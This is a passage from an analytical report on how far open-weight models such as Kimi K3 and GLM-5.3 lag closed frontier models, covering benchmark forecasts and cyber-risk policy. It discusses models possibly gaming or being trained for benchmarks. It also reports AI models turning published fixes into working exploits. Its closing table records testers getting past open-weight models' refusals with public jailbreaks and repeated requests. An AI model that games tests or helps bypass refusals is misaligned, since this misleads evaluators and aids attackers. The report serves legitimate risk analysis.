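The Arena result spread most widely. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reported on launch day that developers in blind tests preferred K3 to every leading US model for front-end coding, and that K3 had tied with Sol on Arena's broader text board. It concluded that America's lead in AI was shrinking by the month, but also warned that K3 had been available for only hours and that early benchmarks might overstate its reliability. Another Axios piece, which Mowshowitz criticises, left out such caveats and was headlined "China just erased America's AI lead".

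Mowshowitz objects that Axios based this on Arena alone. Ethan Mollick, an academic who writes widely about AI, more broadly criticized people for drawing quick conclusions from ratings and nearly saturated benchmarks instead of trying K3 on very hard problems. He also said K3 was roughly where he had expected the trend to be.

Both objections are sound. Winning 57% of votes on web pages is good evidence that K3 was excellent at making web pages, but it can't support a claim about AI in general when the same model is far behind on advanced mathematics and cyberattacks. The tie on the text board covers more subjects, but it is weaker evidence than it looks because ordinary chat requests don't distinguish well between strong models.

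### Why K3's results were so uneven

AI researcher Gavin Leech, in a breakdown that Mowshowitz reproduces, attributed 25% of K3's unusually large benchmark gains to training aimed at benchmarks, 20% to tuning for common uses, 20% to cheating on tests, 15% to distillation from Claude, 10% to new methods and 10% to general ability. These are guesses, but several of the possible explanations are testable.

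If K3's scores come from maximum effort, they should fall more than its rivals' scores when every model gets the same budget of tokens or money. Results from AA-Briefcase give this some support. K3's rating of 1,543 was second only to Fable 5's 1,574, but K3 needed 56 minutes per task, about two and a half times as long as Fable 5. It also took 83 turns per task, compared with 67 for Fable 5 and 50 for Sol. Effort might also help explain the cyber results, because a wordy model gets less done within a fixed limit of 100 million tokens. A run with a higher limit would show whether K3 can get further.

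Distillation left visible traces in K3's behaviour. One user found that it called itself Claude about one time in ten, and others noticed that its reasoning follows Claude's patterns. A model that learned mainly from Claude's answers should be weaker on tasks that Claude refuses. K3's poor cyber results fit that prediction, since Fable 5 refuses many cyber tasks, but its biology results do not. On GeneBench-Pro, a test of judgement in computational biology, K3 beat Opus and GPT-5.5, although Fable 5 refused most of the questions.

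The timing also counts against the idea that K3 owes much to Fable 5 in particular. Because of June's export control directive, Fable 5 had been available to the public for less than three weeks when K3 came out. Moonshot could have used older Claude models for longer. Interconnects and Ball both say distillation played at most a small part, and the biology result supports this view.

A model trained to do well on benchmarks should score well on public tests and worse on private tests of the same skill. K3 doesn't fit this pattern. It did very well on AA-Briefcase, whose tasks are all private, and badly on ExploitBench, which is public. Moonshot may still have prepared for particular public tests, but that can't be the main reason K3 was strong in some fields and weak in others.

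Uneven skill fits the evidence better. If K3's skills are uneven, it should show the same strengths and weaknesses no matter who writes the test or whether the questions are public. It was strong at web pages on Arena and in users' own trials, and at office work on public and private tests. It was weak at advanced mathematics and at building complete attacks. The unevenness could come from the choice of training tasks, a weaker base model or both.

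Poor harness fit is the explanation with the least support. If it were the cause, K3 should do better in Moonshot's own harness, Kimi Code, than in others. But on its in-house coding test, Moonshot AI reports 72.9 in Kimi Code and 73.7 in Claude Code. On DeepSWE, it reports 67.5 in Kimi Code and 67.3 in a simple open harness. Longer sessions could be different because the software is supposed to send K3's earlier reasoning back to it at every turn, and a harness or host that drops this reasoning may make K3 perform worse. Running the same long tasks with and without that reasoning would show how much this matters.

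### The official ECI score

K3 has an official ECI score of 157.3 in Epoch AI's data from 1 September, with a 90% interval of 154.7 to 159.7. It now scores above Opus 4.7 (155.9), which it trailed in its preliminary score, and just below Opus 4.8 (157.7). The first closed model to score higher than K3 was GPT-5.4 Pro, released on 5 March, so K3 was 4.4 months behind at launch, or 4.7 months counted to 27 July. Fable 5 led K3 by 5.2 points, which is also 4.4 months at the frontier's average pace of 14 points a year.

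The official figure falls within Lambert's range and between Mowshowitz's minimum and his median of six months. It also closely matches Ball's impression, because GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 Pro were among the best public models of the first quarter. However, K3's interval is wide enough that, with the closed models' scores held fixed, the lag would be 7.1 months at the bottom of the interval and 2.8 months at the top, so the score does not rule out Mowshowitz's median.

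The Artificial Analysis result now looks less reliable. K3 scored 57 in July but 44 in October, with the same weights, because the index had moved to newer tests. Its July score was three points below the 60 that Fable 5 had scored in June, while its October score was nine points below Fable 5.1's 53. Some of the wider gap may reflect improvements in Fable 5.1, but the older tests had probably made K3 look closer to the frontier than it was.

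### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot's October release, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was a partial experiment because it has the same base model as K3 but much more post-training. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) collects results for both models from Artificial Analysis, and for some tests also gives results for Claude Opus 5.5, then the leading closed model. All results are percentages except the ratings for office work and the index points in the last row.

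| Test | Kimi K3 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (command-line work) | 13 | 67 | – |
| CyberGym-E2E-AA (software security) | 58 | 95 | – |
| AutomationBench-AA (business software) | 58 | 73 | 70 |
| GDPval-AA (office work, rating) | 1,534 | 1,846 | 1,866 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 47 | 52 | 61 |
| CritPt (physics) | 23 | 25 | 32 |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 59 | 61 | – |
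| Intelligence Index | 44 | 55 | 58 |

Extra post-training greatly improved K3's results on tasks with many steps and tools, but barely changed its results on expert knowledge and physics. We would expect this if, as Mowshowitz and Greenblatt believe, the base model was the weaker part. More practice on tasks would then close the gap in agent work but leave much of it open in fields that depend on knowledge from pretraining. The results support the distinction behind Greenblatt's figure of eight months, but they don't confirm the figure itself.

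K3's Terminal-Bench scores again raise the question of whether Moonshot trained specifically for the benchmark. K3 scored 88% on version 2.1 in July, level with the best closed models, and 13% on version 4.0 in October. Version 4.0 is evidently much harder, and without Fable 5's and Sol's scores on it, we can't tell whether K3 fell further than they did. K3.1 Pro then raised the score to 67%, level with Opus 5.5 on general command-line work. On Terminal-Bench Science, which applies the same kind of work to scientific computing, K3.1 Pro scored 38.1% by Moonshot's own figures, against 63.3% for Opus 5.5 and 68.1% for GPT-6 Astra. Either Moonshot trained more for the main test or the model lacks scientific knowledge, and its physics results suggest that missing knowledge is at least part of the reason.

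K3.1 Pro still uses a lot of tokens. It produced 150 million on the Intelligence Index, while the median for comparable models was 87 million, according to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro*. Users' enthusiasm for the new model also deserves some suspicion, because Franzen reports an allegation on the social network X that paid influencers were promoting it.

### Cyber skills after K3

The finding that K3 was well behind on cyberattacks held up. By the autumn, K3 was no longer even the best open-weight model at them, since GLM-5.3 had the top open-weight score in Barry's comparison.

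Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that Moonshot removed hacking data before it released K3.1 Pro's weights. Yet the model did far better than K3 at security work on Artificial Analysis's tests. The most likely reason is that finding and exploiting flaws depends heavily on general programming ability, which Moonshot had worked hard to improve. That also counts against the idea that K3 was weak at cyberattacks only because Claude refuses to discuss them.

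In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported results from three new simulated networks with stronger defences than the one K3 had faced. K3.1 Pro performed about as well as Mythos 5, and neither model completed the hardest network. AISI treats Mythos 5 as the closed frontier of June 2026, and K3.1 Pro's weights were published on 4 November, so the lag is roughly five months. AISI concludes that its July estimate of four to seven months has broadly held.

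On general benchmarks, K3.1 Pro came closer to the frontier than K3 had, but the gap in points then widened. In October it was three points behind Opus 5.5 on the Artificial Analysis index. By 4 December, EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) put it 11 to 12 points behind the newest closed models, although by Raschka's count it still lagged by only 93 days.

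## Forecasting when a capability reaches open weights

The simplest way to forecast when a capability will reach open weights is to take the date on which a closed model first showed it and add the lag:

expected date = date of the closed model + lag

The right lag to add to a closed model's release date is the time open models will take to match that model. Nobody knows this in advance, so forecasters use an estimate from earlier models. The choice of estimate can move the forecast date by half a year.

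### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, the date on the model's *System Card* (2026). Mythos Preview was one of the two closed models behind that spring's jump in cyber ability.

| Lag | Where estimates of this size come from | Forecast date |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | combined benchmark scores, short cyber tasks | 7 August 2026 |
| 7 months | long cyber tasks, Epoch AI's cyber index | 7 November 2026 |
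| 10 months | private tests, upper end | 7 February 2027 |

Kimi K3 was the strongest candidate by the August date, but it completed the 32-step network attack in only one of ten attempts when UK AISI / CAISI tested it. ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed the same attack in six of ten. Ten attempts is a small sample, but a model with a 60% success rate would succeed at most once in ten only about 0.2% of the time. K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, while CAISI had measured 57% for Mythos Preview. Those scores come from separate tests, but both included GLM-5.2, whose scores differed by only about three points.

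GLM-5.3's weights came out three weeks after the August date. Whether the model matched Mythos Preview depends on the definition of a match. It could build complete attacks without human help, but it scored below Mythos Preview on the index that Barry used.

The November date was much closer. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out 6.9 months after Mythos Preview was announced, was the first open-weight model to match Claude Mythos 5 in AISI's tests. Mythos 5 is the later of the two Anthropic models, so K3.1 Pro should match Mythos Preview too. But AISI ran this comparison on three new networks, not the ones it had used to test Mythos Preview, so a match on the same tests is still unconfirmed. If K3.1 Pro matches Mythos Preview on the old networks, the ten-month forecast was about three months too late.

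The seven-month forecast succeeded partly by luck, because Mythos Preview was an unusually large advance. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks and found the model around seven months ahead of the trend. If open-weight models had kept following the old trend four months behind, they would have taken eleven months to match Mythos Preview. K3.1 Pro seems to have taken about seven, which suggests that open-weight developers also moved ahead of their trend. AISI was right to warn in July that its estimate of the lag could not predict this.

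The forecast also has to specify a test on which the closed model showed a new ability. On the science questions of GPQA Diamond, GLM-5.2 came within the margin of error of Mythos Preview after ten weeks (91% against 93%). This is weak evidence of how quickly Mythos Preview's new abilities spread, because Claude Opus 4.6 had already scored 91%. On PortBench, where models rewrite programs in another language, Mythos Preview scored 80% and GLM-5.2 scored 42%.

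### Capabilities that open-weight models have not reached yet

The PortBench result shows only that the lag is longer than three months, because the best open-weight model was still far behind three months after Mythos Preview appeared. Statisticians call such an observation censored because it ended before an open-weight model had caught up.

Leaving out censored cases, in which open models have not yet caught up, makes the average wait look too short because the quick catch-ups finish first. Medical researchers have the same problem when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. They usually handle it with the Kaplan–Meier method, which counts each unfinished case for as long as it was observed.

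In a hypothetical example, closed models have introduced ten capabilities. Open-weight models matched six of them, after 3, 4, 4, 5, 6 and 7 months. The other four are still unmatched after 3, 5, 8 and 9 months. The median wait for the six matched capabilities is 4.5 months.

| Months since the closed model | Capabilities still unmatched and under observation | Matched in that month | Estimated share unmatched afterwards |
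|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | 1 | 90% |
| 4 | 8 | 2 | 68% |
| 5 | 6 | 1 | 56% |
| 6 | 4 | 1 | 42% |
| 7 | 3 | 1 | 28% |

Eight of the ten capabilities are left in month 4, because one was matched in month 3 and another is only three months old. Two of the eight are matched that month, so the share still unmatched falls from 90% to six-eighths of that, or 68%. The share falls below half in month 6, so the median wait is six months instead of 4.5. After seven months, 28% are still unmatched, and the data can't show how much longer those will take.

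The same table can update a forecast as time passes. If a capability has gone five months without a match, the chance that it gets one in the next two months is 1 − 28 ÷ 56, or 50%.

The method assumes that the unfinished cases are otherwise like the finished ones, which is doubtful here. The capabilities that open-weight models have not matched may be the hardest to copy, as the top tier of FrontierMath was for Kimi K3. If so, even the corrected median is too short. One strong release can also match several capabilities on the same day, so ten capabilities provide less evidence than ten independent cases would.

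### Combining estimates that share tests

Averaging several estimates of the lag reduces error only to the extent that their errors are independent, and many of these estimates share data. Raschka, yaroslavvb and Doubleword all used scores from Artificial Analysis. WeirdML is one of the private tests in Ihle's study and is also part of the Epoch Capabilities Index. If a shared benchmark overstates how well open-weight models perform relative to closed ones, every estimate that uses it will be too short.

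For n estimates that are equally uncertain, and whose errors all have the same correlation r with one another:

effective number of estimates = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

With three estimates and a correlation of 0.7, the result is 1.25. Three agreeing estimates are then worth little more than one.

A second example, also with invented numbers, shows how to turn this into a date. Suppose a closed model shows a new capability on 1 January 2027. Two estimates from public benchmarks put the lag at 4 and 5 months, and one from private tests puts it at 8 months. Each has a standard error of 1.5 months. The errors of the two public estimates have a correlation of 0.8, and the error of the private estimate is independent of both.

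Weighting each public estimate at about 26% and the private one at about 47% minimises the error and gives an average lag of 6.2 months. The simple average is 5.7 months, but it counts the public evidence almost twice. The standard error of the weighted average is about one month, so its 90% range is 4.5 to 7.9 months.

The range for this particular capability is wider, because some capabilities spread faster than others. If individual waits vary around the average with a standard deviation of two months, the total standard deviation is √(1.03² + 2²), or about 2.25 months. The 90% range becomes 2.5 to 9.9 months. The forecast is early July 2027, with a range from mid-March to late October. Collecting more estimates of the average would hardly narrow this range, since most of the uncertainty comes from differences between capabilities.

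Weighting the estimates only makes sense if they measure the same thing. If private tests give longer lags because they test different skills, a forecaster would do better to use the estimate whose tests most resemble the capability of interest.

### Will the lag stay the same?

All these calculations assume that the next lag will resemble past ones. In February 2026 Lambert thought this was by far the most likely outcome, with open models remaining six to nine months behind. Doubleword found some support for a constant lag when it measured the lag separately on 18 benchmarks from Artificial Analysis. The average stayed just under five months for the whole period, but the lag in coding fell from 15 months to one or two, while on most other benchmarks it grew moderately.

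Cloutier and colleagues argue that the lag is shrinking. They divide the history of language models into three eras and measure how long open-weight models took to match the first leading closed model of each. They conclude that this time halves with each era.

| Era | Closed model | Open-weight model that caught up | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early scaling | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 3.1 405B | about 17 months |
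| Reasoning | o1-preview | DeepSeek-R1, May 2025 version | 8.5 months |
| Agents | Claude Opus 4.5 | Kimi K2.6 | 4.8 months |
| Agents | GPT-5.2 | GLM-5.2 | 6 months |

The figure for the first era is measured from OpenAI's release of GPT-3.5 Turbo in March 2023. Three eras give only two ratios, and the second depends on the choice of model. With one model, the figure falls by nearly half, from 8.5 months to 4.8, but with another it falls by less than a third, to 6.

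Other choices remove the trend. Cloutier and colleagues also report that DeepSeek V3 roughly matched GPT-4o, the last closed model of the first era, in December 2024. That lag was about 7.5 months, shorter than the 8.5 months of the next era. They start the third era with Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, although they credit Claude Code, generally available since May, as the first successful agent product. Always using the first model of an era is a consistent rule, but it still requires a judgment about when each era begins.

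A shorter catch-up time might also mean only that the whole field is moving faster. If open-weight and closed models both improve twice as fast as before, open-weight models make the same improvement in half the time without getting closer to closed models in ability. Cloutier and colleagues found that the average interval between leading closed releases fell from 213 days in the first era to 120 and then 51 in the next two. More frequent releases don't prove faster progress, but they fit this explanation. The cause hardly matters for forecasting a date, though it matters a great deal for judging whether open-weight developers are gaining ground.

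Another halving would bring the lag to about two and a half or three months, and it would be hard to go much lower. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) points out that even a developer who could copy every innovation immediately would still need to train a new model, which might take three months. Further post-training an existing model can be quicker. Z.ai presented GLM-5.3 about two months after GLM-5.2, using the same base model. But the lag can't keep halving unless open-weight developers make the advances themselves.

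The lag may grow instead in fields such as accounting, law and healthcare, where Lambert expects Chinese developers to struggle. He argues that closed laboratories have to keep finding new kinds of work because customers would otherwise switch to cheaper open models. He admits there is very little evidence yet on how open and closed models compare in these fields.

This is compatible with fast catch-up on coding. Lambert says the focus of benchmarks shifts every 12 to 18 months, and Cloutier and colleagues describe the gap reopening at the start of each era. Open-weight models could take less time to match each successive skill and still lack the newest ones. A forecast for a new kind of professional work should therefore use a longer lag than one for the next improvement in coding, though nobody has the data to say how much longer.

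### Why open-weight developers stay close but behind

The largest disadvantage of most open-weight developers is a shortage of compute, the processing power used to train and run models. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu (Z.ai) combined. Most of an AI laboratory's compute goes into experiments, so a shortage also slows the search for better methods.

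If a developer's compute stays a constant fraction of the leader's, its lag can stay constant too. Suppose every developer's compute grows fourfold a year. A developer with a tenth of the leader's compute has what the leader had 20 months ago. If it uses its compute four times as efficiently as the leader does, it is effectively short by a factor of only 2.5, and the lag is eight months. If the leader's compute then grows from ten to twenty times the developer's, the lag rises to 14 months. Epoch AI thinks the lag has not changed much so far because the overall compute gap probably hasn't either. It expects American data centres and US export controls on chips to keep the lag from shrinking much in the next two or three years, and perhaps to widen it.

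Epoch AI considers distillation, which means training on a stronger model's outputs, the most convincing explanation of how developers with less compute keep up. It estimates, from weak evidence, that distillation can make compute several times as effective, but doubts that this is enough to offset a tenfold shortage of compute. Distillation doesn't need much data. About 4 billion tokens are enough to distill DeepSeek-R1, and MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from Claude.

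Lambert gives distillation less weight, because models now learn much of what matters by attempting tasks themselves. In August he pointed out that a developer can't distill practice environments or the infrastructure to run them. Epoch AI accepts part of this argument. The two accounts differ most about what would happen if closed laboratories stopped outsiders from collecting their models' outputs. The lag should grow noticeably if distillation is the main reason open-weight models keep up, but change little if Lambert is right. Mythos Preview was a partial test, because Anthropic offered it only to selected organisations but developers could still learn from its other models. Open-weight models seem to have caught up with Mythos Preview in about seven months.

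Open-weight developers can buy some of what they can't copy, including training environments. By August, Lambert was hearing that American data companies were selling more and more to Chinese laboratories, though he was very unsure how much. These sales weaken his own case for a widening lag. If someone sells good environments for law or accounting, Chinese developers can catch up in those fields as they did in coding, so the lag will widen only where the closed laboratories keep the data to themselves.

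Ideas also spread when researchers change jobs or work out a rival's method from public hints. Epoch AI gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, which a small academic team came close to reproducing within seven months. Closed laboratories can benefit from copying too, and open-weight models are especially easy to study.

Epoch AI thinks the richest laboratories probably have the best researchers, partly because junior staff at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for living costs. Lambert instead stresses Z.ai's skill and the benefit it gets from its ties to Tsinghua University. Both can be right, because good researchers explain why a developer with a tenth of the compute isn't much further behind, but don't give it an advantage over rivals who also have good researchers.

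### Decisions about release

Lambert thinks release timing is probably the biggest reason Chinese labs stay near the frontier. He estimates that Z.ai releases a model within days of finishing it, while OpenAI and Anthropic take months. Z.ai can spend that time on further training. If he is right, the lag could change by months just because American labs spent more or less time testing their models.

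The faster cycle might also help open-weight developers in the long run. Epoch AI warns that closed labs can use their best models to speed up their own research, which would widen the lag even if the compute ratio stayed constant. But Lambert notes that if this self-improvement depends on user data, labs that release sooner will get that data sooner.

Not every developer that could publish weights does so. After DeepSeek-R1, Baidu gave up its commitment to closed models, while Alibaba has recently leaned towards closed releases. Axios reported that Z.ai at first gave only selected security partners access to GLM-5.3, and released the weights two weeks after the announcement.

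A forecast should estimate when a developer outside the closed frontier will train a matching model and whether any such developer will publish one. Whether they publish matters because a decision never to publish can change the forecast, while a two-week delay hardly affects it. The probability of publication can be high even if each developer is undecided. If four developers have matching models and each independently has an even chance of publishing, the chance that at least one does is 94%. But a single government order could stop all four, in which case that estimate would be far too high.

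### How earlier forecasts have done

Doubleword, a company that sells services for running AI models, predicted that an open model would reach the frontier on 3 December 2026. This forecast is the easiest to score because it named a day. It was wrong, since by Raschka's count the best open-weight model was still about three months behind on that day.

The same post contained a more accurate forecast, which assumed that the lag would stay at the 18-benchmark average of just under five months. Its author preferred this to extending the downward trend in a single combined index. AISI's result for K3.1 Pro in December implies a lag of about five months in cyber skills, and Raschka's figure is about two months shorter than the 18-benchmark average.

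Lambert's range of six to nine months from February now looks slightly too long. His later estimates were three to six months, though changes in the benchmark indexes he uses may explain part of the difference.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in May that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). Axios contrasted this with the release of Kimi K3 ten weeks later, as a sign of how quickly an American lead can shrink. The objection is weak because K3 rivalled the leading closed models on general benchmarks but was far behind them at cyberattacks. A fairer test is how long China took to match Mythos Preview. Moonshot offered K3.1 Pro through its own service on 23 October, 6.5 months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. If K3.1 Pro is as capable as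 Mythos Preview, the gap was just within Amodei's range, and an estimate from the middle of that range would have overstated the lead of his own company, which sells closed models.

It is too early to judge Epoch AI's expectation that the lag will not narrow much within two or three years. The halving claim can't be tested until a new era begins and people agree that it has begun.

### From downloadable weights to wide use

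Not everyone can run a model on their own computer once its weights are published. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 1.4 terabytes even when stored at four bits each. That is about the combined memory of 44 graphics cards with 32 gigabytes each. Most people will use such a model through a company that hosts it, while companies with large servers can run their own copy.

Smaller models reach the same capability later. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the performance of the frontier within a year. If that holds for Mythos Preview, such a model would match it by April 2027, only five months after the weights of K3.1 Pro came out. Capable models are getting smaller. GLM-5.3 scored higher than Kimi K3 on cyberattacks in Epoch AI's index, with about 750 billion parameters, roughly a quarter as many. But running it would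 still take about twelve consumer graphics cards.

The one-year rule is probably too optimistic for a capability like this. It comes from 2025 and describes general performance, while Mythos Preview was far ahead of the trend in one field. Shrinking a model also weakens some abilities much more than others. When DeepSeek distilled R1 into a 7-billion-parameter model, the score on the mathematics benchmark MATH fell only from 97% to 93%, according to figures that Epoch AI reproduces. On GPQA, which requires more scientific knowledge, it fell from 72% to 49%. Skills that depend on broad knowledge should therefore take longer to reach home computers than a forecast based on mathematics scores suggests.

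## Safety arguments that rest on the size of the lag

Once a model's weights are public, its developer can no longer monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model. People on several sides of the dispute over open weights therefore base safety arguments on the size of the lag. Some say it gives the world time to prepare. Others say it is so short that restricting closed models achieves nothing. Still others say open-weight models need no rules while they trail.

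The dispute is also commercial. *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, contrasts Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who wants the United States to develop more open models, with Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who favours more caution. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, Anthropic did not sign a letter supporting open weights, but said it supports open-weight models without dangerous capabilities. Some arguments for open weights do not depend on the lag. *Media Monitor* cites Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute, who thinks the clearest argument for open weights is that they prevent a concentration of power.

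### Time to prepare

AISI argues that the lag gives defenders time to prepare. While only closed models have a dangerous cyber skill, defenders can use those models to find and fix flaws before attackers get the same skill without safeguards. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, calls such a period an "adaptation buffer". She thinks society should use it to become more resilient, because nobody can hold back the spread of a capability for long.

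The argument assumes that defenders get the capability first, that attackers cannot get it elsewhere in the meantime, and that defenders can finish their work before open-weight models catch up. It needs the forward-looking lag for the dangerous skill, counted from the day defenders get access:

time to spare = lag − (time to find a flaw + time to fix it + time to install the fix)

Suppose defenders take one month to find a flaw, the software's maintainers take two to fix it, and a hospital takes two more to install the fix. The hospital has two months to spare if the lag is seven months, but is exposed for a month if the lag is four. AISI puts the lag in cyber skills at four to seven months, and a cautious defender should plan for four, because finishing late does far more harm than finishing early.

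Finding flaws is now the fastest step in securing software. Anthropic gave selected defenders access to Claude Mythos Preview through a programme called Project Glasswing, and the defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues. Aspen Digital's *beyond model restrictions* notes that Anthropic did not release the underlying data. It argues that progress is now limited by the work of confirming flaws, the capacity of maintainers and the ability of organisations to absorb the fixes.

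The newsletter Resilient Cyber cites a finding by the security company Endor Labs that developers had patched fewer than 5% of the thousands of recently confirmed open-source flaws. Some of these were probably too new for anyone to have fixed, so the share should rise. Large companies are fixing flaws in record numbers. Microsoft's monthly updates fixed about 570 in July, 620 in August and 972 in September, according to Schneier's blog entries tagged "vulnerabilities".

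Customers then have to install all these fixes. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) explains that security teams often test a fix first, in case it crashes their systems, and that many fixes require downtime. Most attacks exploit known flaws that the victim has not yet patched.

### When the fix itself helps attackers

A published fix shows attackers where the flaw is. They can exploit the flaw until the fix reaches users, a period called the patch gap, but doing so used to take expertise that few people had. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview turned 8 of 18 recent Firefox fixes into working attacks without human help.

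By October an open-weight model could do similar work. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes tests of GLM-5.3 at Epoch AI. The model used fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped, and it produced a working attack on each of the six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October. It had up to 48 hours for each, and its fastest attempt took 12 hours. Similar attacks on Google Chrome failed, although Epoch AI spent about $100,000 on computing for them.

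The patch gap is measured in days, much shorter than the lag of months. Defenders can use the months before an open-weight model arrives to clear old flaws, but afterwards every new fix gives attackers a short time to exploit the flaw before users get the update. Publishing thousands of fixes during the head start also creates thousands of these openings. Firefox and Chrome already ship updates every week, and Ament and colleagues think even that may be too slow. They recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship, and shipping them sooner. Software makers can make these changes during the lag and still benefit from them afterwards.

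Keeping fixes private is difficult, though. In October several groups used GPT-5.6 Sol to find critical flaws in PHP, a language that runs a large share of websites. *The Hackening* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the plan was to deploy the fix before announcing the flaws, but the secret got out more than six hours early. Dan Lorenc, who had shipped fixed versions ahead of schedule, said his team rediscovered the problem the same night a researcher warned them something was coming.

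The lag also gives preparation time only to defenders with access to closed models. A small software team outside Project Glasswing may get its first strong security model when someone publishes the weights, on the same day as attackers. The journalists Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai makes this point in its own defence, arguing that open-source developers and smaller security teams should have advanced defensive tools too. This is the best reply to the preparation argument as AISI states it, because a longer lag does little for defenders who must wait for the weights. Giving more vetted defenders access to closed models would answer the objection without shortening the lag.

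### Lambert's case that the risk is overstated

In *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, published in Interconnects in April, Nathan Lambert called a delay of 6 to 18 months between closed and open models "a total blessing", but he disputed that an open-weight model as capable as Mythos would be a catastrophe. He wrote that people had predicted great danger from open weights after GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-4 in 2023, and that both waves of concern had passed. He estimated that running a model of Mythos's size would take about a hundred of Nvidia's H100 processors and cost around $10,000 a day, which means far fewer people could use it than could download it. He conceded that cyberattacks might be a red line for releasing weights.

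In early October he went further, writing that the world would have been more or less fine if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos's weights in April. He thought attacks would have increased, but as an acceleration of existing trends rather than a sudden jump in risk. His main evidence was GLM-5.3, which he considered as capable as Mythos at the relevant tasks. Its weights had been public for over a month with little visible effect.

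The quiet September is weaker evidence than it looks. GLM-5.3 arrived almost five months after Mythos Preview, and defenders had spent that time fixing flaws. September therefore doesn't show what would have happened if GLM-5.3 had been released in April, before that work began. A month is also a short time for criminals to adopt a new tool and for victims to notice attacks.

The cost estimate is also outdated, because attackers don't need their own servers. Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 through hosting companies and paid about $1,000 for each Firefox version. But its Firefox research cost more than $100,000 in total, so a newcomer could not have done the same for $1,000.

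Later in October, a wave of serious flaws came to light, including the ones in PHP. On 30 October, Lambert (2026) largely stood by his view in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, but said he was nervous about it and that "fine" might be the wrong word. He expected an expensive period while the software industry learns to work differently. He also noted that an attack requires more than an exploit. In Epoch AI's Firefox test, for example, the attacker would still have needed to get people to visit a malicious website.

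Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #192*, instead attributes the lack of major damage up to then to the fact that most of the important hacks had been the work of researchers and authorised testers, and he thought the calm was "borrowed time". If Lambert is right, harm should level off as companies fix their software, but if Mowshowitz is right, it should grow as criminals catch up with the researchers. October's disclosures can't show which of them is right, and they provide little evidence about open weights in particular, because researchers found the PHP flaws with a closed model.

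### When similar models are already free

The marginal-risk argument compares the harm a release makes possible with the harm people could already do without it. EA Crux Project's *Open Source Safety* traces the idea to a framework from Stanford HAI. If an equally capable model is already freely available, releasing another adds little risk.

Developers have written versions of this argument into their safety policies. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allows the company to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. The company must first confirm that the risks have changed, and must announce the adjustment. Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 reserves its most serious category for models that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, which a model can hardly do if similar models are already available.

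Lambert's claim about April is also a marginal-risk argument, because he compares an accidental release with one that was coming anyway. The lag then determines how much harm the release adds:

added harm ≈ extra harm per month × months by which the release brings the capability forward

A model adds about one month of harm for each month it is ahead of the next comparable open release. If it is seven months ahead, those months are likely to be worse than average because defenders lose the time they would have spent preparing. The added harm can be close to zero only if the lag in the dangerous skill is also close to zero.

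A benchmark that overstates the ability of open-weight models makes a closed developer's safeguards look less useful than they are. Suppose the best open-weight model can do 40% of a set of dangerous tasks and a closed model can do 80%. On a benchmark that the open-weight model's developer prepared for, the two models score 75% and 80%. The closed developer might conclude that dropping its safeguards would add only five percentage points to the share of dangerous tasks attackers can do, when it would add forty.

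The choice of test can have the same effect even when every score is accurate. GLM-5.2 was far behind Mythos Preview at building exploits but nearly matched it on the science questions of GPQA Diamond. Judged by GPQA Diamond alone, publishing Mythos Preview's weights in July would have changed almost nothing.

Inflated scores can also make the risk of releasing a model seem too large. If a developer has trained its new open-weight model for a public cyber test, the model will look more dangerous than it is. The direction of the error depends on whether the inflated score belongs to the model awaiting release or to one already available.

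A better objection to the marginal-risk argument is that the baseline keeps rising. If ten releases each add four points to what anyone can do, every developer can truthfully say that its own release changed little, but together they add forty. Comparing each new model with those available on a fixed date, as well as with the latest free model, would show the total increase. Two models with equal scores can also differ in risk if one is much cheaper to run, because more people can use it.

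### What safeguards add

Marginal risk should be measured against what an attacker can actually use, which depends on a model's safeguards as well as its ability. The nonprofit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cyber and biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks, while Opus 4.7 refused so many that SaferAI could not finish the cyber benchmark with it.

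Other testers have tried to get past the refusals of open-weight models with prompts alone:

| Source | Model | Requests | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | 30 openly malicious cyber requests | refused most, even with public jailbreaks |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | 10 tasks in building exploits | refused none |
| AISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | short cyber tasks | refused occasionally, but complied after a few repeats |
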